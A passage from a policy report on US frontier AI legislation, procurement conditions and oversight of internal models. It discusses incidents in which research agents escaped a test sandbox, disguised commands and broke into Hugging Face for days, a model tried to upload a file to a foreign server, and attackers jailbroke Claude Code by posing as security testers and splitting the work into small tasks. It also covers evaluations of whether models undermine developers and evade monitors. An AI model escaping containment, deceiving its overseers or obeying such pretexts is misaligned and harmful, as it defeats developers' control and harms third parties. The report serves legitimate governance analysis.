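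SB 53 has the most detailed whistleblower rules of these American laws and bills. If an employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents tells state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, the developer may not punish them for it. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised one.

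These rules also cover general-purpose models below the 10^26 threshold, so an employee could report a dangerous early checkpoint. But the rules protect only staff whose job involves managing such incidents. An engineer who came across the agents' message board by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act has none either, which is a serious omission for a bill that covers internal models.

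### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

Whether the July break-in counts as a critical safety incident depends on how each law defines the term. This assumes that OpenAI's research model was above the computing threshold, which is likely but not public. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list the same four types of incident, but SB 53 counts two of them only if they cause death or bodily injury.

| Type of incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | The July break-in |
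|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Any such access | No theft of weights reported |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Covered | Covered | Damage far too small |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Any loss of control | Reportable only under the FRONTIER Act |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Arguable under both |

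Because nobody was hurt, the break-in could qualify under SB 53 only as deception. The state would have a reasonable case, because agents disguised some of their commands and attacked a real company. SB 53 excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not whether agents would mislead OpenAI.

OpenAI could reply that a model can break through a sandbox without deceiving its developer, and that it saw no effect on its monitors' logs. The company makes the first judgment about whether to report, and a cautious lawyer might well advise it to report. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a journalist could not use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

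The FRONTIER Act would much more clearly have required a report. It does not define "loss of control," but agents escaping a test environment and attacking another company for more than two days should meet any sensible definition. If the 72-hour reporting period had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack.

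An earlier report would have been more useful. Staff noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but it could take a long lawsuit to decide whether that gave the company a "reasonable belief" that it had lost control. OpenAI might also argue that a model in training was not yet "used in interstate or foreign commerce," as the bill requires.

Even the broader definition leaves out some kinds of unauthorized access. In April, unauthorized users of Mythos apparently gained access to the running model, not its weights. The FRONTIER Act lists only access to weights, so Anthropic might not have had to report the incident.

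California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in, under laws much older than SB 53. The caption of Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta filed the complaint on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had failed to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

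A win for the state would show that general law can cover testing and training even where the model is not for sale. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. A court order would matter more, and Bonta wants one that makes the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But the state filed the lawsuit four months after the attack, which makes it a slow way to control a training run.

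### Gaps in the rules for internal models

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a 2025 Senate bill. They found three gaps: unclear scope, fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. Their comparison predates the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act.

The laws' scope is unclear partly because neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. A company might run 30,000 agents for one weekend, or let 20 researchers use a model every day for a year, and it is unclear which counts under the statutes. Kwon and Casper suggest considering what a system does instead of how much it is used, with criteria such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can access sensitive systems and whether it runs with weaker safeguards. They acknowledge that regulators would struggle to verify these. A limit on the total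 computing used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might not track the danger closely.

Fixed assessments are a problem because an internal model has no release date to mark changes. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily through February and gives it new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company classes each change as minor, it owes no new disclosure until the next quarterly summary. OpenAI's research models fit this pattern. OpenAI trained them in May and June, and the attack came in July. A company reporting at the end of each calendar quarter could have sent one summary before the attack and the next more than two months after it.

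The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap for the largest companies by requiring their outside assessors to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid.

Regulators' lack of information may be the hardest gap to close. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let the Energy Department demand code and weights from developers. But the department would first have to know which developers to ask, and it would have no reason to ask about a model used only inside a company. Registration solves only part of this problem. New York's register identifies companies but not the models they run, and the FRONTIER Act's register would list names, addresses, owners and contacts.

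California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents when the suit was filed but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested that claim, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. If the claim is right, OpenAI's public disclosures left out most of the incidents, and the state learned of those because it investigated.

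Companies have good reasons to protect some of this information, since a leak could help rivals or thieves. Kwon and Casper answer that other industries have managed to share sensitive information with regulators. American nuclear plants, for example, have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it arrives. ARI proposes a standing team of examiners for AI developers, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

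### A laboratory with no product

The size thresholds create another gap, because they can exclude a company that is building a dangerous model but has earned no money. Suppose a laboratory has no product or revenue. It has spent $600 million a year on AI for three years, including $200 million on training in the past year, and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Law or proposal | Company-size test for the main duties | Does the laboratory meet it? |
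|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | No |
| FRONTIER Act | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | No; it spent $1.8 billion but earned nothing |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | No, but it would if it spent more |
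| ARI's August 2026 proposal | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory with no revenue is therefore exempt however much it spends, even though the Act's revenue threshold looks far stricter than California's, at a tenth of the amount and measured over three years. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to meet only one of the two tests.

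This laboratory would still be a "frontier developer" under both California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 would require it to report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, but would not fine it for failing to report an incident. Nor would it need a framework, a plan to secure its weights or summaries of internal risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would face daily fines for a late report, and the commerce secretary could suspend its work. However, it would not have to register, so officials might not know about that work.

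Affiliates' revenue counts under both texts, so a research laboratory owned by a large technology company would still be covered. An independent laboratory might cross the FRONTIER Act's threshold through interest alone. If it kept $2 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest, it would earn $80 million a year. The bill does not define gross revenues, so the laboratory's main duties could depend on whether interest counts.

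Officials could not close this gap on their own. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier rules should apply to developers based on features of the company, such as its spending on AI research, rather than features of each model. This approach suits internal risks because security against theft, control of insiders and supervision of research agents all depend on how a company behaves across its models, including those it never releases. A company-based rule also applies before anyone knows which models will be dangerous.

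SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act only partly follow this approach, because a company must first train a model above the computing threshold. A test based on spending alone could cover a company that spends heavily on harmless AI products and miss an efficient developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A revenue test spares small companies, which was one of California's stated aims. But the legislators wanted to spare small companies "behind the frontier," and a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell may be at the frontier.

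### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is reportedly rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance the new version without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. It would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. That is close to what ARI proposed in August. The current bill, H.R. 9925, lapses when this Congress ends in early January unless it becomes law first, so a later version would have to start the legislative process again.

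Anthropic's draft is one of several competing proposals. It would protect whistleblowers, which H.R. 9925 does not, and require regular reviews by outside evaluators. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further and would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain, since President Trump can veto what Democrats pass.

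The largest change in Trahan's reported redraft is that it would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. H.R. 9925 as written would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. For a laboratory with no product, the bill would replace California's unenforceable reporting duty with one backed by fines. But it could remove the duty to have a framework for a developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years.

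Even the July text of H.R. 9925 would let states set rules for the AI their own governments buy. California could still put safety terms in its contracts if it lost much of SB 53.

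## Whether purchase conditions change conduct beyond the sale

A developer may change how it handles all its models because one customer set a condition for one of them. If this happens often, purchase conditions reduce more risk than their wording suggests. Supporters of these conditions can point to federal programs that seem to have worked this way, although few people have measured the effects.

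### How a term can spread

Cost is the simplest reason a purchase condition might change conduct beyond the sale. A separate government version needs its own tests, updates and support staff, so a developer that has to meet a federal standard may build it into the version everyone gets.

Some safety measures also have a large upfront cost but can then be used for other models. Suppose a contract requires tests of whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. Once the developer has hired the chemists and written the tests, running them on another model costs fairly little. A secure storage system for model weights can also hold the weights of models that the government never buys.

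Other customers may copy a federal purchase requirement. A bank or state government without AI experts can ask for whatever federal agencies ask for, and the developer then has far more revenue at stake than just its federal contracts.

Suppliers may act even before a contract term exists. Tillipman writes in her June article that the largest contractors tend to "get in line" once the government signals what it wants. Within days of Executive Order 14409, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, although the order was voluntary and agencies had not yet written the framework. OpenAI may have had other motives, since, as Tillipman points out, joining a voluntary scheme is also the best argument against a mandatory one.

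### What earlier purchasing rules changed

Tillipman's first precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how well their products met the standard. Other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same documents, and she says vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions.

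She gives no measurements. In its assessment for fiscal year 2023, GSA found that less than 30 percent of agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and other technology fully met the accessibility standards, more than 20 years after they took effect. This is weak evidence about commercial software, but it shows that technology covered by a well-known purchasing rule can still often fall short of it. Lawsuits under the Americans with Disabilities Act have also pushed companies to improve accessibility, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from purchasing.

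FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services, began in 2011 as White House guidance to agencies. It became a practical requirement for selling to federal agencies, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A nonprofit now runs a program modeled on it for state and local governments. But the largest cloud companies also built separate services for government. Amazon opened its first government-only region in 2011, which suggests a second product line can be worth the cost when the customer is big enough.

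A 2023 break-in at Microsoft gives evidence both for and against the idea that purchase conditions change a company's wider conduct. Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce Departments. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work on government ones too. Although Microsoft had been through FedRAMP, a federal review board called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate. The State Department caught the hackers because it paid extra for detailed activity logs. It took public embarrassment for Microsoft to extend this protection more widely. Within weeks, after talks with the federal cybersecurity agency, the company agreed to give customers worldwide wider access to such logs at no extra charge.

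The third precedent, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is the Pentagon's program for checking its contractors' security. Before CMMC, contractors mostly graded themselves. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement. CMMC adds outside assessors for many contracts, but the Pentagon only began writing it into contracts in November 2025, so there has been little time to measure its effect.

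CMMC applies to systems that handle certain government information. Many contractors therefore keep that information in a small, walled-off part of their network and leave the rest unchanged. An AI developer could similarly apply purchase conditions only to the copy of a model it runs for an agency.

### Two measured effects

Better evidence comes from outside technology. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller studied workplaces that became subject to the affirmative action rules for federal contractors under Executive Order 11246. Five years later, the Black share of a workplace's employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying to the workplace. Miller thinks this was partly because employers had improved how they screened applicants and kept using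 the better methods.

In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel compared California cities that required green construction for their own public buildings with similar cities that didn't. In the cities with the requirement, private developers also built more certified green buildings, and more local professionals trained in the certification standard.

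The objection is hard to dismiss because these studies show that a purchase condition's effects can outlast the contract and reach people who never signed one. But the Labor Department could audit a contractor's whole workforce, and tenants can see a green building's certificate. A developer's internal models have no comparable audit or visible certificate unless someone adds inspection rights.

### Could voluntary testing become compulsory?

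Tillipman argued in June that procurement can make participation in the executive order's testing scheme compulsory in practice, even though the order disclaims mandatory licensing. Congress could require participation for federal purchases, as it did with accessibility. The White House could have purchasing officials turn the scheme into contract clauses, as it did with its order against "woke AI." Or a single agency could give credit for participation when it compares bids.

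An agency can press developers to join the government's frontier testing without announcing a new policy. Suppose it scores bids out of 100, and two developers are 3 points apart. If the agency gives 5 points for having gone through the testing, the trailing developer can win by taking part while its rival stays out. The rival will probably join next time, without being ordered to. Once every serious bidder takes part, the agency can make participation a minimum requirement with little resistance.

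Agencies have good reason to want this, because most can't judge a frontier model's cyber capability themselves and no official wants to have picked the model behind a major attack. Part of the process already exists, since CAISI agreed in March to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform for trying out and adopting AI. Contractors that build on a frontier model might also demand that its developer participate, to protect themselves against a False Claims Act case if they certify something untrue.

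Her prediction is plausible, but there was little sign of it coming true by early December. The published accounts of GSA's clause mention no duty to join the framework, and Energy's clause contains none. Agencies could be giving informal credit that outsiders can't see, so this is only partial evidence against it.

Secrecy probably weakens the effect, because a supplier can't comply early with a standard it hasn't seen. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, partly so that Congress could use it when writing legislation.

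A bidding advantage would also matter mostly for models that developers hope to sell, so developers would have little reason to submit a research model.

### What would spread to internal models and training runs

The savings from maintaining a single product line do not extend to internal models, because these have no customer version to merge with. Developers already pay to run different versions for their staff, including some that do not refuse requests, because the differences are useful to them.

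Security requirements are probably the strongest case for spillover, because the same system may hold both sold and unsold models. If a contract requires two people to approve any copying of a sold model's weights, exempting the unsold models would take extra work, so the developer may apply the rule to them even if the contract doesn't mention them.

Even so, researchers may resist because they copy checkpoints often and want quick access, which gives a developer a reason to keep a looser system for research. OpenAI moved the checkpoints behind the July attack to restricted storage only after the attack, when it had been a federal supplier for more than a year. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting for a top secret clearance, but unauthorized users still got into Mythos. A clearance concerns the handling of classified information, so it was never designed to prevent that, but neither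 company's experience suggests that federal business automatically improves security elsewhere.

Whether a safeguard spreads beyond the sale also depends on how its cost grows with use. A nerve agent test is expensive to create but cheap to repeat, while monitoring costs more with every hour a model runs. Suppose a contract requires monitoring for a service that uses $50 million of computing a year. At OpenAI's estimate of a 20 percent surcharge, the monitoring would cost $10 million a year. Extending it to $5 billion of research computing would cost another $1 billion a year. Reusing the software would save little compared with the computing bill.

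Limits on internal research are the least likely to spread. A rule requiring human approval before agents start training runs could slow the developer's most valuable work, and no customer would see whether staff followed it. A bank can copy a federal demand for test results on the model it is buying, but it has much less reason to ask how many agents the developer uses to design its next model, and no practical way to check the answer.

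Wanting to stay in favor with officials might lead a supplier to behave somewhat better beyond the sale, because incidents eventually become public and embarrass it. But it also gives the supplier a reason to keep quiet about incidents nobody else has noticed.

### "Any lawful use" and weaker safeguards

The government can also use its buying power to ask for fewer safeguards. In the January strategy that called for "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment," as Tillipman noted in March. GSA's March draft clause would ban refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies and give agencies the right to integrate AI tools into their systems for "any lawful government purpose," according to MeriTalk.

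Officials have reasonable reasons to want such terms. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a private company's usage policy can restrict it further without a public vote. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the model will refuse a task. Some refusals are too cautious. Tillipman recalls ChatGPT declining to say whether a needle or a device was better for piercing her daughter's ears.

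But vendors also use refusals on topics where a model is unreliable. A model that has to answer every medical question may give a confident wrong answer, even though the same draft clause demanded truthful outputs. Tillipman notes that the draft did not settle who would bear the loss if an agency relied on such an answer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told MeriTalk that the terms would force vendors to remove safeguards and scare responsible companies away from government work.

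The draft did not require companies to retrain models or change their weights, which limits how far it could have weakened safeguards. A vendor could remove filters and instructions from the government's version, but some refusals come from training and would remain. However, it can be hard to tell whether a refusal comes from training or from a filter or instruction, so a cautious vendor might weaken both kinds.

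A developer that relaxes safeguards for the government might also relax them for the public, to save money by maintaining a single product line. That seems unlikely for the most dangerous requests, because the developer faces lawsuits and bad publicity if its public model helps someone build a weapon. Developers also make separate government models. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said they refused less when working with classified information.

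If a developer retrains a separate version of a model to refuse less, it creates another set of weights that could be stolen. Government staff and contractors, who far outnumber the employees of any AI developer, can also misuse it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful government activity, but not theft or crimes by insiders. Pressure from government buyers could also affect a developer's internal work, if staff conclude that their employer's largest customers see safety reviews as an obstacle. Nobody has measured this effect, and OpenAI kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its own Pentagon agreement.

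### A firm-wide promise without a purchase

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers much of what current purchase conditions miss, but it isn't part of any contract. It calls on companies that train or deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems;
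- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' and internal team's reports.

If OpenAI had adopted and followed the first of these before July, the controls would have had to cover the research models that attacked Hugging Face, because the accord applies whether or not the company plans to sell a model.

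President Trump signed the accord with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both host other developers' models for agencies and train their own.

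Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time." The companies were already taking or had promised some of the measures, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Existing law could still give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. A person harmed by a developer's model might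 therefore cite the accord in a negligence suit. Both routes are slow and would usually begin after something had gone wrong.

The accord's vagueness would make either case harder. It does not set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of the audit. Her company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. New California laws creating a process to validate AI auditors may help.

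The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies' lawyers may therefore prefer loose standards to strict ones.

Companies have a mixed record on promises like these. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average was 54 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent. In an August 2025 preprint of the study, the average for securing model weights was only 17 percent. A company may protect its weights well and disclose little about it, so the low score partly measures secrecy. But outsiders can't tell weak security from limited disclosure, which is a serious weakness when no one inspects whether companies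 keep their promises.

OpenAI took the most visible step since September on November 16, when it announced its agreements with the four outside evaluators and linked the agreements to the accord. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. The team will examine three things that a normal purchase does not cover: whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether models tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it.

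The evaluators' access has limits. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff Apollo can interview. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. The newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the project and considers the evaluators credible, but notes that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised on September 12.

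The accord alone probably does not explain this. Altman made his promise before it, and California sued OpenAI on the same day the company announced the agreements. The federal government's role as a customer may also have influenced the company, but outsiders cannot separate these motives.

The other commitments now have dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies agreed at a December 3 meeting with administration officials to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

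An agency could then make the accord a purchase condition by requiring suppliers to certify that they follow it. A knowingly false certificate could expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act, which is a stronger incentive to comply than a moral obligation. The government would still have to prove that the certificate was false, which would require a much clearer definition of an independent auditor.

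## Estimating how much of the risk contract terms leave untouched

Spillover could make purchase conditions more useful than their wording suggests, but the risk they miss depends first on what they can require directly. The untouched share is the fraction of catastrophic risk that arises where a given condition does not apply. We can't calculate it from past catastrophes, because none of the incidents described so far comes near SB 53's thresholds. A rough estimate has to start from the legal duties a contract could copy, the places where smaller incidents have happened, or explicit guesses about how the risk divides.

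### Which of SB 53's duties a contract could impose

SB 53 gives large developers 14 main duties. Ten are duties to address a particular subject in a safety framework, and the other four concern release reports, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The table shows the weakest kind of purchase condition that could impose each duty in full for a model on sale. The three kinds, from weakest to strongest, are delivery conditions, model conditions and firm-wide conditions.

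| Duty under SB 53 | Weakest condition that could impose it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: use of recognized standards | Model | Little |
| Framework: thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Model | Little |
| Framework: safeguards based on test results | Model | An agency might accept safeguards on its own copy alone |
| Framework: review before release or extensive internal use | Firm-wide | The part about release needs only a model condition |
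| Framework: outside assessment | Model | Assessors may need to see internal systems |
| Framework: updates | Model | Little |
| Framework: security of unreleased weights | Firm-wide | A model condition could cover early versions of the model on sale |
| Framework: response to critical safety incidents | Firm-wide | A model condition could cover incidents with the model on sale |
| Framework: internal governance | Firm-wide | Depends on which other duties it has to enforce |
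| Framework: risk from internal use | Firm-wide | Little |
| Release reports | Model | An agency might accept a private copy |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Firm-wide | Little |
| Incident reports | Firm-wide | A model condition could cover incidents with the model on sale |
| Whistleblower protection | Firm-wide | Federal law already protects contractors' employees |

Eight of the duties in SB 53 need a contract condition that covers the whole firm, and six need one that covers the model. A condition that covers only the copy delivered to the agency is not enough for any of them, because SB 53 concerns harm to anyone and that copy is one of many.

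These numbers depend heavily on how much of each duty the government insists on. Four more duties would fit a model condition if the government accepted just the review before release, and accepted weight security, incident response and incident reports that covered only the model on sale. Only four of the 14 duties (29 percent) would then need a firm-wide condition. But the California Legislature wrote the framework duty to cover all of a large developer's frontier models, and the release report to cover every new one, while a model condition covers only the models agencies buy. If the government insists on full coverage, all 14 duties need a firm-wide condition. The share of duties that a model condition can't impose therefore ranges from 29 to 100 percent.

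The whistleblower entry is the hardest to place. Federal law already forbids most contractors from punishing an employee for reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," which is nearly the same phrase SB 53 uses. Federal law also protects employees whose jobs don't involve managing incidents. But a court might ask how a danger in a research cluster relates to the federal contract, and the answer isn't obvious.

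A weak condition can sometimes get officials more information than SB 53 gives the public. The statute lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it keeps the removed text for five years. An agency could ask for the full version before buying, as an ordinary delivery condition, and would learn a good deal about models it never orders.

Counting duties measures the legal reach of contract terms but is only a weak measure of danger. Adopting recognized standards and protecting unreleased weights count equally, although the theft of a frontier model could do far more harm than a missing standard. A government contract also cannot impose any of the 14 duties on a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

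### Where the disclosed incidents happened

The incidents described so far are mostly about models that escaped during training and testing, so a fair count also has to include misuse of products on sale. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002 and believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them.

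The group used Claude Code, a coding agent that anyone could buy, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The group got into a few of its targets. Claude also made up some results, including login credentials that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

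Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. The following count includes both cases, with each disclosure counted once even if it covers several victims.

| Stage | Incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training | ROME's cryptocurrency mining; OpenAI's agents in May and June 2026; OpenAI's run of September 20 | 3 |
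| Testing | The Hugging Face break-in; Anthropic's three breached organizations; Anthropic's visa applications; Meta's case; Google's case | 5 |
| Internal use | OpenAI's long-running model that posted to GitHub | 1 |
| Released product | GTG-1002; the extortion campaign; unauthorized access to Mythos | 3 |

Nine of the 12 incidents happened before release or in internal use. A model condition could have applied to at most the other three, which involved released products. A firm-wide condition on every supplier could have applied to all but ROME, whose developers had no federal contract. No incident began with an agency's own copy of a model.

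Some of these entries are debatable. OpenAI's long-running model was doing an internal evaluation when it posted to GitHub, so that case could count as testing. The Mythos entry is debatable because Anthropic had released the model only to partners. The table omits two incidents because their stage is unclear: the Medicare portal incident and the hijacking of a German website in May, which Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, attributes to OpenAI's agents. It also omits a case that combines testing with a model from another company. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) says that Cohere, an AI developer, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

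The 75 percent figure also depends heavily on what counts as one incident. The California attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If those 80 include OpenAI's four entries in the table and replace them, the total becomes 88, of which 85, or 97 percent, happened before release or in internal use. But OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts misusing its products since early 2024. Adding 40 of those to the original 12 incidents lowers the share to 17 percent. Many of the networks ran scams or propaganda, which are much less serious than anything frontier laws target, but many of the 80 losses of control may have been minor too.

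### Why incident counts are a poor guide

Developers supplied most of this evidence about themselves. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. On September 16, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it isn't sure they matter. This will probably raise its number of reported incidents, and a company with a higher threshold for disclosure could look safer than it is.

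California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and the attorney general's office says the company did not answer detailed questions about the 80 incidents. OpenAI replies that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. Mission Local reports that the independent investigators could examine only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13.

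Some kinds of incident are much easier to notice than others. If an agent breaks into another company, the victim may complain. There is no outside victim when a model quietly corrupts the training data for its successor, or when an engineer misuses an unfiltered model and hides the logs. A skilled spy may copy a model's weights without the developer finding out. The fact that the table contains only one case of internal use is therefore weak evidence that internal use is safe. Misuse can also go unnoticed, because nobody monitors a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

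The worst harm alleged so far involves a released product. People have filed more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. The allegations don't fit SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct. Still, measuring risk by alleged deaths instead of break-ins would shift attention from testing to products on sale.

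Catastrophic risk also depends on the chance that each incident becomes a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 agents escape each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that two groups a year seriously try to build a weapon with a public model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The escapes would cause an expected 0.0008 catastrophes a year and the weapon attempts 0.002. The weapon attempts would be about 2 percent of the incidents but 71 percent of the risk. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and different guesses could easily reverse the result.

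### California's first incident summary

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Companies must state in each incident report whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, so the office could report those incidents separately, although the law doesn't require it to. The attorney general must also start publishing a similar annual summary of whistleblower reports.

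The first summary may leave out most of the incidents in the table. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The state did not adopt the argument that the agents' disguised commands amounted to reportable deception. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that the threshold is too high, or that companies aren't reporting.

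The summary will also be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) noted before the law took effect. Researchers may be unable to tell whether they already know about a reported incident. And the law doesn't require the office to publish anything from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, which probably contain the most relevant evidence any government holds on this question.

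A panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that the state require reports of more kinds of incident and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom had asked for ways to cover loss of control. If the legislature agrees, later summaries will include more incidents from testing, partly because of the new definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, which it could do well, though probably not with its first summary.

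### Expert views on where the risk arises

Expert judgment could in principle fill the gap, but the published views differ and often answer slightly different questions.

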